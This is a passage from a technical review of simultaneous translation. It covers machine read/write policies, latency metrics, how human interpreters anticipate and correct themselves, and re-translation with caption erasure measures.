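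In *Monotonic Infinite Lookback Attention for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2019), Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues used this trigger only to decide how far to read. A second, ordinary attention mechanism covered everything read so far when the model chose each word. This design produced better translations than wait-k at many levels of latency. *Monotonic Multihead Attention* (2019) gives each of the model's attention mechanisms its own trigger. The system writes only when all of them have stopped reading, so one slow mechanism can delay a word.

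These systems can wait for a late verb, but their training data can also make them wait unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues point out that in the mountains example, an adaptive model learns to wait for the fourth Chinese word before translating anything, because the reference begins with "there". This avoids an unsupported guess, but it delays the listener for a reordering that the translation never needed. Training also differs from use, because the model trains with a blend of possible stopping points but in use has to pick one and keep the word it wrote there.

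In *Adaptive Policy with Wait-k Model for Simultaneous Translation*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2023) asked whether the missing input would change the next word. For every prefix in the training data, they compared the model's probabilities for the next output word with those it gave after seeing the whole sentence. If the difference was below a threshold $\lambda$, they treated writing as the right action. Calculating this difference requires the whole sentence, so they trained a small network to estimate it from the prefix. They had trained the underlying translation model on wait-k schedules with randomly varied $k$, which prepared it for prefixes of many lengths.

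The paper's main measure was cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no word in common. In the Bush example, suppose the model gives "met" a probability of 0.8 and "spoke" 0.2. If the sentence ends in a meeting, the full-sentence probabilities are 1 and 0, and the distance is about 0.03. If it ends in a speech, the distance is about 0.76. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the same prefix is therefore labelled "write" in one training sentence and "read" in another, only because the sentences end differently.

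The network cannot distinguish these two cases, so its best estimate is the average, $0.8 \times 0.03 + 0.2 \times 0.76 \approx 0.18$. This is below 0.2, so the system writes "met" and is wrong one time in five. Hindsight labels do not harm the policy here, because the training data include both endings in their true proportions and the network averages over them. A lower threshold would make the system wait, but the same threshold applies to every word, however easily the listener could recover from a mistake.

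Across three language pairs, this policy matched or beat the best earlier systems. For German to English, Zhao and colleagues also limited the system to four READs in a row and found that this improved the balance between quality and delay. With that limit, a system that is still unsure after reading four words in a row has to guess, as wait-k does.

### Waiting for stable output

Some commit rules need no trained controller. A speech translation system usually receives audio in chunks of 300 milliseconds to 2 seconds and can translate all the audio so far each time a chunk arrives. *Low-Latency Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition and Translation by Partial Hypothesis Selection* (2020) introduced *local agreement*, which commits the longest opening that two successive translations share. If the system first produces "President Bush spoke" and then "President Bush met with", it commits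 "President Bush". If the next translation is "President Bush met with Putin", it adds "met with". The paper also describes a simpler rule, *hold-n*, which withholds the last $n$ words of each translation.

*CUNI-KIT System for Simultaneous Speech Translation Task at IWSLT 2022* (2022) generalises local agreement to $n$ successive translations. It also considers what the alternative translations in the system's search have in common. Using two successive translations works well in practice. *NAIST Simultaneous Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2024* (2024) uses two and controls delay only through chunk length. With longer chunks, each agreement is based on more new speech but arrives later.

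Agreement shows only that the last chunk did not change the translation. If the chunk contained a pause, or a place name that does not help predict the verb, the system may repeat the same weak guess and commit it. This is another form of the one-step-ahead mistake from the previous section. The opposite error occurs when the second translation replaces "big mountains" with "large mountains", and the system withholds the phrase even though its meaning was never in doubt.

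Two methods from autumn 2026 train a model to produce such stable openings itself. *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation* (2026) teaches it a partial translation anchored to the translation of the full sentence. *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026) gives an exact rule for speech. Let $f$ be the model's translation of the whole recording, and $\ell_j$ the number of opening words on which $f$ and its translation of the first $j$ chunks agree. After chunk $i$, the model should have committed the first

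$$m_i = \max_{j \le i} \ell_j$$

words of $f$. The maximum ensures that the committed text never shrinks, even if a later partial translation is worse than an earlier one.

The word "met" enters this target whenever an early guess matches the full translation, so some examples train the model on lucky guesses. As with Zhao and colleagues' labels, this is harmless if the training data also contain enough sentences in which the same guess failed. The synthesis margin $\delta$ lets the target include words that the model ranked slightly below its top choice. Suppose the full translation continues with "met", to which the model assigns probability 0.35 after the current chunk, while it assigns 0.45 to "spoke". With $\delta = 0$, the target stops before "met". With $\delta = 0.15$, it includes "met", since $0.35 + 0.15$ exceeds 0.45. The model then learns to commit sooner, but partly from words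 it had considered less likely, which brings back some of the forced anticipation that Chen and colleagues tried to remove.

Attention can also indicate whether a model has received enough input to translate. EDAtt and AlignAtt are two rules that use attention this way in speech models trained on complete recordings. The model translates the audio so far, and the system checks which part of the audio each new word attends to. If a word depends mainly on the newest audio, the speaker may still be in the middle of the relevant phrase, so the system holds the word back. If the attention is on older audio, the system outputs the word.

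This rule catches words based on half-heard speech, but it may miss words the model guesses before hearing any of the corresponding speech. If the model wrote "met" because it had heard "Moscow" two seconds earlier, there would be no audio for the verb yet, so the model's attention could rest on "Moscow" and the rule would let the verb through. Zhong and colleagues found that unsupported words depend heavily on earlier output, which suggests that this risk is real, although they studied text and a different policy.

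### Speech and text in one stream

Systems increasingly use language models that take in speech directly. Attention rules were hard to apply to these models because the rules relied on a separate set of weights linking the output to the audio, which many of the models lack. *DOA* (2026) instead derives a cut-off from the attention inside the language model. With this method, two existing models, Phi4-Multimodal and Qwen3-Omni, translated English into German and Italian without retraining, with low delay and quality close to that of full-recording translation. *SimulU* (2026) uses attention in an older kind of model to translate long speech into speech. The attention weights help determine what to output and which old audio to discard.

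*CRESiST* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the schedule into the model's input. Chunks of speech and pieces of translated text alternate in a single sequence, in the order the model receives and produces them. The model can therefore reuse its earlier calculations and continue indefinitely without cutting the speech into sentences. Yang's method instead uses extra computation to reinterpret old output after each new word.

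A small component in CRESiST decides whether to read or write. During training it tries different schedules, the language model scores them for meaning and delay, and the component learns to reproduce the best ones. Le and colleagues report that CRESiST achieves the best combinations of quality and latency so far on test sets of single sentences and long talks. Later sections examine the remaining problem of turning a score for a whole schedule into decisions at particular moments.

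A general language model can also explain in words why it waits or writes. In an example from *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026), the model reads "we trained the language" and waits because the object is incomplete. After reading "model", it treats the clause as complete and writes the Chinese for "we trained the language model". This rule is easy to understand, but a clause can look complete and still continue. If the next word had been "evaluators", the Chinese already written would have named the wrong object. In the same paper, the model can also drop filler words and summarise, which a later section covers.

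### What latency figures leave out

Researchers compare all these systems by translation quality at a given delay, so a flawed delay measure can change which policy looks best. Ma and colleagues designed average lagging to replace two measures that had obvious defects. One counted the source words the system read between writes, but didn't measure how far behind it already was. The other averaged the share of the source read before each output word, so wait-1's score fell with sentence length, from 1 for a one-word sentence to 0.75 for a two-word sentence and nearly 0.5 for a very long one.

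The average lagging of a wait-k system can be less than k. In an example from Grissom and colleagues, the German sentence "ich bin mit dem Zug nach Ulm gefahren" (word by word, "I am with the train to Ulm traveled") means "I traveled by train to Ulm". The source has eight words and the output six, so the length ratio $r$ is 0.75. A wait-3 system has read 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 source words when it writes each output word, while an ideal translator with no lag would have read 0, 1.33, 2.67, 4, 5.33 and 6.67. The average lagging is the mean of the differences, 2.17 words.

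Average lagging counts output words only up to the first one written with the full source in view. A system that waits for the whole sentence scores 8. One that outputs "I" after reading the first word and then waits for the rest scores $(1 + 6.67)/2 = 3.83$, although its other five words come no earlier than the first system's.

*Better Late Than Never* (2025) uses as its reference the average delay between each output word and the source word it translates, which is closer to what a listener experiences. The results below show this delay for the same sentence, measured in words rather than seconds.

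| Schedule | Average lagging | Average delay per word |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the whole sentence | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| Say "I", then wait | 3.83 | 1.83 |
| Wait-3, guessing "traveled" | 2.17 | 0.50 |

The early "I" is an improvement, but average lagging greatly overstates it. In the last row, "traveled" comes four words before its German counterpart, so it contributes a delay of −4 to the right-hand column. Average lagging would still be 2.17 if the guessed verb were wrong, because it depends only on when words appear.

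*Better Late Than Never* reports that automatic measures can approximate this reference closely when researchers use them carefully. One source of bias is the tail, the words a system writes after the speaker has finished. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes three further problems:

- Researchers average the delay within each sentence and then across sentences, so a short sentence counts as much as a long one. If a three-word reply has a delay of 1 second per word and a thirty-word sentence 5 seconds, the reported figure is 3 seconds, although the average word arrives 4.6 seconds late.
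- Measures based on average lagging compare each word with an ideal translator that speaks at an even pace, while real speakers pause and reorder.
- The scores are very sensitive to mistakes in matching the translation to the source.

The same work notes that negative delays can distort a system's real latency.

Test conditions also matter. Papi, Polák and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 papers in *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?* and found that most research used speech that people had already divided into sentences. A system in use has to find those boundaries itself or work without them. Some latency figures also leave out computation time, which favours a policy that retranslates everything after each chunk.

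In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026) tested spoken output on longer recordings. On clips of about 45 seconds from German to English, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 had a delay of 5.9 seconds and a quality score of 88.6, while Hibiki-Zero had 3.3 seconds and 79.5. On English talks of about ten minutes, delay built up over time. Near the end of the speech, translated sentences in Japanese ended more than 200 seconds after the originals. The average delays for that direction, 2.4 seconds for SeamlessStreaming and 9.4 for Seed LiveInterpret, do not reflect this because the calculation leaves out words produced after the source speech has ended.

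Seed LiveInterpret did not fall steadily behind when translating into Chinese. Chinese sentences generally took less time to say than the English originals, while Japanese ones usually took longer. Gu and colleagues could treat WRITE as taking almost no time because their system only had to produce text, which took milliseconds. A system that speaks must finish one sentence before starting the next, so if its translations take longer to say than the originals, it falls further behind however well it times each commitment, unless it speaks faster or says less.

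## How human interpreters anticipate the speaker

A wait-k system has to guess whenever its schedule requires it to output a word before it has received the source text for that word. Human interpreters also face verbs that come late in the sentence, but they can choose whether to guess, and they have several ways to avoid it. Interpreting researchers usually use the word *anticipation* only for guesses that the interpreter says aloud.

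*Prediction* happens earlier, in the interpreter's mind. Amos and Pickering (2025), in *A new perspective on models and theories of simultaneous interpreting*, define it as activating some aspect of an utterance, such as its meaning, grammar or sound, before hearing it. An interpreter can confidently predict a verb and still wait to hear it, so prediction, unlike anticipation, isn't a commitment. Amos and Pickering also distinguish prediction from *integration*, which is understanding a word quickly after hearing it because it fits the context.

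On a recording, prediction and integration can be hard to tell apart. The interpreting scholar Marianne Lederer described interpreters who say a word at the same time as the speaker, or so soon afterwards that they must have had it ready. Lederer called this "freewheeling", because the interpreter is listening only to check the prediction.

### Set phrases and knowledge of the situation

Some cues are in the language itself. Van Besien (1999), in *Anticipation in Simultaneous Interpretation*, repeats an example from a parliamentary debate. The speaker begins "Namens meiner Fraktion darf ich" ("on behalf of my group may I"), names two rapporteurs, mentions their work, and only then reaches "danken" ("thank"). By then the interpreter has already said "I should like to thank the two". The German opening is a stock way to begin a debate speech, so an experienced interpreter knows what is coming.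 Grammar can help too, since a German speaker who says "meine ich mich" ("I believe myself") and then "in agreement" will end with a verb such as "to be", which adds nothing the interpreter needs.

Interpreters also take cues from who is speaking and where. Guarini (2023), in *Rethinking anticipation*, recalls a conference on migration at which almost every leader described migrants as an asset, until Hungary's prime minister said that his country did not really need them. An interpreter who knew his views would have been ready for this, rather than misled by the earlier speeches into expecting the same message.

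Cues from the surrounding words are hard to separate from knowledge of the situation. When Angela Merkel told the European Parliament that Europe must give innovative answers to climate change, the interpreter said "offer" two seconds before the German verb. The word "answers" makes "offer" likely, but so do the rest of the speech and Merkel's known opinions, so Guarini doesn't try to identify which kind of cue produced a guess. Van Besien concludes that knowledge of the situation matters most, because it played a part in almost every case, while the surrounding words gave a clear cue in only three. But Van Besien also found the two kinds of cue almost impossible to tell apart, so the evidence for that ranking is weak.

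### Guesses in a real meeting

Van Besien looked for anticipations in the French interpretation of about 55 minutes of German discussion, which Lederer had recorded at a meeting of an international group that financed railway equipment. Two professional interpreters had taken turns during the meeting, and each later interpreted the other's parts from tape, which gave two complete versions. Together they anticipated the speaker 78 times, an average of once every 85 seconds across the two versions. In 60 of the 78 cases they anticipated a verb, as one would expect from German word order.

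Van Besien judged 49 of the anticipations (63%) correct and the other 29 approximate, but had no category for wrong guesses. In one case, a speaker said in German that a committee had approved a test programme. The interpreter said "studied" before hearing the verb, then added that the committee had adopted it. The interpreters corrected themselves like this in only four cases. Some approximations needed no correction. When a speaker asked colleagues to raise a figure from 1.2 to 1.4 million francs, the interpreter first said "modify" and then told them to write 1.4 million in place of 1.2, so the listeners lost no information.

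Giving partial credit for an approximate verb changes the earlier calculation, in which a wrong verb was worth 0 and waiting was worth 0.9. If 63% of guesses are exact, guessing beats waiting when an approximate verb is worth more than about 0.73.

The 63% covers only the guesses the interpreters were willing to say aloud, so it doesn't show how well they would do if a schedule forced them to guess. They had also attended the meeting before they worked from the tape, so they may have remembered how some sentences ended.

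### Predicting without speaking

A rate of one anticipation every 85 seconds could mean that interpreters rarely predict, or that they predict constantly but rarely voice their predictions. Researchers have run experiments to find out which explanation is right.

In an experiment by the interpreting scholar Ghelly Chernov, interpreters translated the ending they expected a sentence to have instead of the actual one. They may not have been predicting, because, as Amos and Pickering point out, they did not speak before the real ending arrived. They may have listened to the whole sentence and then reconstructed it from what made sense. If so, waiting for the end of a sentence does not always protect an interpreter from a wrong expectation.

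Hodzik and Williams (2017) studied German sentences that end with the verb. According to Guarini's summary, 20 advanced students of German repeated the sentences aloud in German as they heard them. Another 22, along with trainee and practising interpreters, translated them into English. In both tasks, people processed the final verb more easily when the context pointed strongly towards it. Context mattered more than how often the words occur together in the language. However, a verb that fits its context may also be easier to integrate into the sentence after it is heard, so people may not have predicted it.

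Eye-tracking avoids this difficulty because it records what people do before they hear the word. In Altmann and Kamide's study of ordinary listening, people looked at a picture of a cake as soon as they heard "eat", before hearing "cake". They did not do this after "move", which fitted the other objects too. Amos, Seeber and Pickering (2022) used the same method with people interpreting from French into English. Both trained interpreters and bilinguals with no training looked at pictures of predictable words before hearing them. A later study tested students before and after two semesters of training. The students predicted words both times, and training had no clear effect.

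Amos and Pickering conclude from results like these that prediction is a routine part of interpreting, as it is of ordinary listening, and that it happens much more often than counts of spoken guesses had suggested. They had earlier theorized that interpreters use their own speech-production system to predict how the speaker will continue. In this theory, the process also activates the matching words in the other language, and the interpreter sometimes says them early.

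Chernov gave prediction an even larger role, arguing that simultaneous interpreting would be impossible without the redundancy that makes speech predictable. Others regard prediction as a skill that grows with practice. Guarini describes a study in which professional Turkish–English interpreters used noun endings effectively to predict what came next. In another, learners of Spanish with interpreting experience were better at predicting the end of a word from its first syllable. Chmiel, however, found that trainees became faster at translating words, but that neither training nor experience improved their anticipation. These results may be compatible, because the gains with experience involved small cues in grammar and sound, while Chmiel and the eye-tracking studies tested predictions from the meaning of the sentence.

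Feedback can affect prediction in reading. Amos and Pickering describe an experiment by Brothers, Swaab and Traxler in which some readers repeatedly saw the word they expected, while others repeatedly saw a less likely one. The first group read predictable words faster than the second, and a group with mixed results fell in between. It is not known whether interpreters' predictions respond to feedback in the same way.

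### When the late word is "not"

German often puts "nicht" ("not") near the end of a sentence, so an interpreter who anticipates the verb but not the negation says the opposite of what the speaker meant. Guarini asked nine professionals to interpret two political speeches from German into English, one read at 100 words a minute and the other at 140. The analysis covered 202 translations of sentences with a late negation. Some translations combined two strategies, so the counts below add up to slightly more than 202.

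| What the interpreter did | 100 words a minute | 140 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the negation while still finishing the previous sentence | 34 | 46 |
| Waited in silence | 38 | 6 |
| Followed closely behind the speaker | 19 | 20 |
| Changed the order | 15 | 2 |
| Left the sentence out | 2 | 11 |
| Anticipated | 2 | 3 |
| Other | 7 | 2 |

Interpreters anticipated the speaker in only five of the 202 translations, and they spoke a negation early in only one. In the other four, they mostly indicated where the sentence was heading without stating its content. One interpreter said "unfortunately" before hearing that Germany had not overcome racism. The same interpreter began another sentence with "however" before hearing that a hope had not come true, and a colleague began that sentence with "but" just as the speaker reached "not". Guarini calls this *pragmatic anticipation*. It commits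 the interpreter to less than a verb would, since many different pieces of bad news can follow "unfortunately".

The early negation came in a German sentence that begins with "many citizens trust the EU" and ends with "not". One interpreter said "do not trust" after hearing only "trust". The speaker had just said "the simple truth is", which suggests an unwelcome message. A second interpreter said "many citizens", stopped for lack of information, then dropped the sentence and translated the next one.

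Anticipation may be rare because of the harm a wrong guess would do. In the earlier formula for irreversible mistakes, a reversed meaning with a loss of 1 raises the threshold for guessing from 0.9 to 0.95. The negation may also be harder to predict than an ordinary verb. Counting anticipations in positive sentences from the same speeches would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Guarini did not do this. In 80 of the 202 cases, the interpreter was far enough behind the speaker to hear the negation and had no need to guess.

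Hearing the negation did not guarantee a correct translation either. One speaker said a measure would not put an end to tax competition between countries. An interpreter who had already heard the whole clause said "We will not enter into tax competition", which is nearly the reverse.

The interpreters disagreed about how risky anticipation is. One rarely used it and preferred to start with the least committal word, then refine it. Another guessed freely and corrected any mistakes. The early "do not trust" came from an interpreter who worked for the European Patent Office, where listeners complain after a few seconds of silence that they are getting no translation. Listeners who don't know German notice a pause at once but may never notice a wrong guess, so their complaints push interpreters to speak early whether or not they guess well.

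### What waiting costs, and how to avoid a guess

While waiting, an interpreter must remember everything the speaker has said since the last translated word. Amos and Pickering cite measurements from the 1970s by David Gerver, in which interpreters lagged 5 words behind a speaker at 95 words a minute and 8.5 words behind at 164. Both lags are just over three seconds, but the interpreter must remember 70% more words at the faster speed.

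Interpreters who pause get brief relief, because they only have to listen. The strain comes later, when they must translate the words they have held in memory while the next sentence is already arriving. Seeber and Kerzel named this the "spillover effect". Waiting during one sentence can therefore harm the translation of a later one, and scoring each sentence separately would attribute the harm to the wrong decision. Guarini's counts are consistent with this. Interpreters waited much less and omitted much more in the faster of two speeches, although the speeches also differed in content.

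Interpreters can also keep talking without committing themselves. The simplest method is *stalling*, or adding neutral words such as "we have to see that". The listener hears no gap, but stalling is harder than waiting silently because the interpreter has to speak and remember at the same time.

A more useful filler prepares the grammar for whatever comes next. In the railway meeting, a speaker was building up to the claim that if more railways abandoned the common design, the group's great effort would be weakened. The interpreter inserted "on devra constater que" ("we will have to recognise that"), which postponed the verb by about nine seconds. Another interpreter changed the word order. The speaker said "I can the explanation that Mr L. wanted gladly give", and the interpreter began with "the explanation that Mr L. is asking me for" and had heard the verb by the end of that phrase. Van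 Besien calls both methods *structural anticipation*, although neither involves guessing a word. One of the two interpreters used them five times and the other once, so they may be a matter of personal style. An interpreter can also use a general verb, such as "address" when the speaker may be about to say "solve". The value of doing so depends on the trade-offs worked out earlier.

Interpreters can also split a long sentence into short ones that follow the order of the original. They call the extreme version the "salami technique". Guarini found that the professionals split sentences to some degree almost all the time, so splitting could not be counted as a separate choice. Splitting reduces the number of words to remember and often removes the need for an early verb. It works less well with a late negation, because a segment that ends before "nicht" may leave out the word that decides the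 meaning.

### From the laboratory to the booth

Professional interpreters usually prepare for an assignment by reading about the subject and the speaker. Guarini's nine participants knew the speakers, the occasions and the general topics, but had no chance to prepare further. They worked from home on recordings of other people reading the speeches aloud. One found it distracting to hear a woman read a speech by Olaf Scholz, and said that interpreters normally ask for speeches to be as spontaneous as possible. The participants might have anticipated more often with more preparation.

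The eye-tracking experiments show that people can predict while interpreting, but not how often a real speech gives them the chance. The researchers chose words that are easy to predict and showed a picture of the right answer on the screen. Van Besien's material comes from a real meeting, but from only two interpreters. Van Besien and Guarini both recorded what interpreters said rather than what listeners understood, so their data don't show how much a wrong guess or a missing sentence mattered.

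### Machines that drop and split

*Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (January 2026) gives a language model some of these human options in addition to READ and WRITE. With Drop, the model leaves out fillers, repetitions and false starts. Sentence_Cut splits a long sentence into shorter ones, and two other actions merge repetitive phrases and replace repeated nouns with pronouns. In one example, the English source is "we got a graph with the right nodes". A standard German translation puts the whole description of the nodes before the word for "graph", so the translator has to wait for the description before translating "graph". With Sentence_Cut, the model writes the German for "we got a graph" and then starts a new sentence, "It had the right nodes".

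The researchers first measured the average quality and delay of translations made with each action. They then included these averages in the instructions for Qwen3-8B, the model that chose an action at each step. The table shows BLEU and average delay for translations from English.

| Method | Chinese | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salami technique | 57.2, 2.52 s | 47.5, 1.18 s | 50.2, 2.96 s |
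| All four new actions | 62.4, 2.28 s | 47.8, 1.17 s | 55.3, 2.52 s |
| Drop and Sentence_Cut only | 62.8, 2.12 s | 50.0, 1.18 s | 55.3, 2.61 s |

Drop and Sentence_Cut improved quality in all three languages. They reduced the delay in Chinese and Japanese but hardly changed it in German. The advantage over the salami technique comes partly from choosing when to split. In one example, the salami version left "on GitHub" at the end of the sentence, where it sounds unnatural in Chinese, and the new system moved it to its usual place.

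The delays are simulated. The system works with text, and under the main instructions the model sees the whole source sentence but must act as if the words were arriving one at a time. The translations were nearly identical when the researchers gave the model only the prefix and did not let it change earlier output. The timing method also inserts a pause whenever a translated word would come before its source word, so a correct early guess could never reduce the measured delay. The results therefore cover ways to avoid guessing but not anticipation.

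BLEU can also give a mistranslation the higher score. One source sentence describes training a model to decide whether a text belongs to a category. The new system's Chinese translation scored 53.67, even though it says that the model classifies texts "regardless of whether" they belong. The salami version keeps the original "whether" but scored only 32.16.

In a further test on the 100 sentences with the longest delays, the researchers altered the averages in the instructions so that one action looked better than it was. The model used that action more often, which shortened the delay and slightly lowered the quality. Its choices therefore depended on the results reported for each action.

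## Correcting a commitment already made

An interpreter who says "met" before hearing the verb may learn a few seconds later that the president gave a speech. The listeners have already heard "met", so the interpreter can only add a correction. A captioning system that makes the same mistake can replace the word on the screen. Both are forms of *repair*, the explicit correction of something already said or done. Repair makes the audience work harder, and some people may already have acted on the first version.

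### Noticing, stopping and replacing

In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) analysed 959 corrections by 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots for a listener to draw. A typical correction was "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue". The speaker notices that "left" is wrong and stops three syllables after saying it. "Uh" signals trouble, and the speaker then goes back to "from" and replaces "left" with "pink".

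Speakers often failed at the first step. Levelt knew the colours in each pattern, so he could also count the wrong colour names that speakers left uncorrected. They corrected 218 of the 472 wrong names, or 46%. They corrected 57% of those at the end of a phrase but about 15% of those furthest from the end, which suggests that people check their own speech most closely as a phrase finishes. In Levelt's theory, people check their speech by listening to themselves much as they listen to others and comparing what they hear with what they meant to say. They can also check "inner speech" before saying it aloud.

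Speakers usually stopped as soon as they noticed a problem, although they tended to finish a word that was itself correct. They broke off the faulty word in 23% of error repairs, compared with 7% of repairs to wording that was merely imprecise or unclear. Levelt suggests that breaking off a word tells the listener it is wrong. *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking* (2008), an analysis of 448 repairs, describes a choice between stopping immediately, which is best for accuracy, and talking on until the correction is ready, which is best for fluency.

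The signal between the two versions also helps the listener. Speakers used a signal in 62% of error repairs and 28% of repairs to wording. "No" and "sorry" mostly followed errors, while "dus" ("thus") often introduced a more precise wording and never followed an error. The signal and the first word of the correction were almost always enough to show how the new words fitted into the old sentence.

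### Why interpreters find each step harder

Someone who says "blue" while looking at a red dot can notice the mistake immediately, but an interpreter who guesses a verb can't check the guess until the speaker says the verb. By then, the interpreter may have said several more words that depend on the guess, so the correction has to go back further.

If Levelt is right that people check their speech by listening to it, interpreters also have to divide their listening between the speaker and themselves. The speaker keeps talking while the interpreter makes a correction. At 164 words a minute, the faster of Gerver's two speeds, a two-second correction adds five or six words to those the interpreter already holds in memory.

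According to *Translational Self-Repairs in Trainee Conference Interpreters* (Mirek, 2022), Gerver took interpreters' corrections in 1975 as evidence that they monitor both the speaker and themselves. This challenged the view of some scholars that the demands of interpreting made correction impossible.

### What interpreters correct

Christelle Petite studied eight professional interpreters working from English into French or German at four international conferences. They corrected errors and also reworded phrases that were already right. Petite distinguishes repairs that bring the translation closer to the original from those that make the translation easier for the audience to follow.

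Dayter (2020), in *Variation in non-fluencies in a corpus of simultaneous interpreting vs. non-interpreted English*, cites a study by Petite in which 12% of repairs changed the message itself, compared with 1% in Levelt's data. Interpreters might well change the message more often because they start speaking before they know all of it. However, Petite's category also includes changes to sentence structure, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

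Dayter compared English interpreted from Russian with English spoken directly, using 77 political speeches, briefings and interviews totalling about 130,000 words. Stumbles such as mispronounced words, broken-off words and false starts made up 0.84% of the interpreted words and 0.34% of the directly spoken ones. Interpreters also corrected themselves more often. But a smaller share of their corrections improved wording that was already acceptable (24%, against 39% for people speaking directly), perhaps because an interpreter has less authority to adjust the message.

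In Dayter's study, interpreters corrected 94% of their stumbles and the original speakers 95%. The difference was not statistically significant, although Dayter writes in the abstract that interpreters repaired fewer. Both figures are about twice Levelt's 46%, mainly because the two studies counted different things. Anyone can hear that a word has been broken off, but a listener has to know that the dot was red to recognise a fluent "blue" as an error. Dayter's 94% therefore doesn't show how often interpreters correct a fluent but wrong verb.

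Bakti and Bóna (2017), in *Self-monitoring processes in simultaneous interpreting*, compared professionals and trainees working from English into Hungarian. The two groups differed, but individuals also varied widely. The interpreters produced far fewer repetitions, restarts and other signs of self-monitoring than people speaking Hungarian spontaneously. Dayter used a different kind of comparison speech, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Interpreters had the text of the speech for about 40% of Dayter's corpus, so many of the original speakers were probably reading aloud, which produces fewer stumbles than spontaneous talk.

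The number of repairs is a poor guide to how well someone is interpreting. In *Self-repair and motivation in legal and medical simultaneous interpreting* (Şener Erkırtay, 2025), seven final-year students interpreted two speeches from English into Turkish. They made 134 repairs in the legal speech and 82 in the medical one, although they found the legal speech easier and thought they had done better on it. All the students interpreted the medical speech first, so tiredness may have contributed to the higher count in the legal one.

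Most of the difference came from repetitions, with 76 in the legal speech and 34 in the medical one. One student explained that repeating words gave them time to reformulate a sentence. The student often started before the speaker had completed a meaningful unit, for fear of falling behind, and then forgot how the translation had begun. Some repairs thus result from committing too early, even when the first words were not wrong.

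### Errors of understanding

Interpreters who misunderstand a speaker may still say exactly what they intend to say, so they can't catch the mistake by comparing their words with their intention. They will notice it only if something later in the speech contradicts their understanding.

*The roles of language proficiency, working memory, and anxiety* found a pattern consistent with this among students interpreting from English into Chinese. They detected and repaired errors of vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation well but struggled with *conceptual errors*, or errors of meaning. Students with better working memory repaired more conceptual errors correctly, while anxiety made these errors harder to repair.

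These students were doing consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter waits for the speaker to pause before translating. They had to remember longer passages but didn't have to listen to new speech while correcting themselves, so the finding may not apply to simultaneous interpreting.

In the simultaneous studies, some students also repaired a small problem and missed a larger one in the same passage. Mirek recorded seven students interpreting two popular science talks from English into Polish after two and a half months of training. One talk describes a man who lost his girlfriend and "his entire social life". A student said that the man had lost his wife, corrected this to girlfriend, and added that he had also lost his life. In Şener Erkırtay's study, a student broke off a word to find a better one for "almost", then named Italy instead of Portugal as a former authoritarian state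 and did not correct it. These examples don't show how often this happens.

### When interpreters leave an error alone

Interpreters sometimes notice an error and decide not to correct it. Mirek cites Sylvia Kalina, who counts leaving the error as a repair strategy because a correction can itself disrupt the speech. Too many corrections can also make interpreters sound as if they are thinking aloud.

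An interpreter can serve the listener by leaving a small mistake uncorrected. Correcting "shown" to "presented" would take time from the next sentence and add almost nothing. But if the interpreter missed a "not", the listener needs the correction even if it makes the next sentence worse. Many errors fall between these two, and the interpreter must judge their importance before hearing how the speech continues.

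Mirek's teaching advice is to make corrections unobtrusively, for example by not apologising or by working the right version into a later sentence. This keeps the speech flowing but may hide that anything was wrong. One student said "my friend, my patient" when the speaker had mentioned only a patient, and a listener could easily conclude that the man was both. By contrast, an interpreter in one of Petite's examples gives the wrong name for a United Nations body, says "excuse me" in German, and then gives the right name.

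Such signals may be rare. Dayter found only one in the interpreted English and two in the original, all versions of "sorry". In a corpus of speeches from the European Parliament, signals accompanied between 22% and 37% of broken-off words in the English material, so practice seems to vary. These studies, like those of anticipation, recorded what interpreters said but not whether listeners understood it. An audible correction may also hurt an interpreter's reputation more than an unnoticed error, an incentive discussed in a later section.

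### Rewriting captions

A captioning system can translate everything said so far each time new words arrive, and replace the previous version on the screen. Researchers call this *re-translation*. The last version is based on the whole sentence, so it can correct early mistakes, but viewers may see the text flicker as it changes.

Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2020), in *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation*, give an example in which the German verb "verlangsamen" ("slow") comes last.

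| New German word | Caption | Words erased |
|---|---|---|
| Neue | New | – |
| Arzneimittel | New Medicines | 0 |
| könnten | New Medicines | 0 |
| Lungen- | New drugs may be lung | 1 |
| und | New drugs could be lung and | 3 |
| Eierstockkrebs | New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer | 4 |
| verlangsamen | New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer | 5 |

The last column shows *erasure*, the number of words the system would have to delete from the end of the old caption before it could continue with the new one. If $o_i$ is the caption after update $i$, then

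$$E_i = |o_{i-1}| - |\mathrm{LCP}(o_{i-1}, o_i)|,$$

where the bars count words and LCP is the longest opening that the two captions share. *Normalised erasure* adds up these numbers and divides by the length of the final caption. Here it is 13/8, or about 1.6 words erased for every word that remains.

The last update changes only "be" to "slow", but its erasure is 5 because every word after the change counts too. *Opportunistic Decoding with Timely Correction for Simultaneous Translation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposes a *revision rate* that compares captions position by position, so this update counts as one change. The whole example has four such changes among the 32 words in its seven versions, which gives a revision rate of 12.5%. Neither measure accounts for meaning. Changing "could" to "may" makes little difference to a patient, while changing "may" to "cannot" would make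 a great deal, yet both are one-word changes.

Revision also complicates the measurement of delay. Arivazhagan and colleagues count a word as delivered only when it and everything before it have stopped changing. "Ovarian cancer" appears after six German words but counts as arriving after seven, because the earlier word "be" has yet to change. They call this view pessimistic because it treats text that may still change as useless, even though a viewer would have learned what the sentence was about one word earlier.

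Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2019), in *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation*, explain why researchers need to measure stability separately. A system that can revise freely might keep making risky guesses, because correct guesses would reduce its delay and it could replace the wrong ones. The constant changes, which erasure measures, would irritate viewers.

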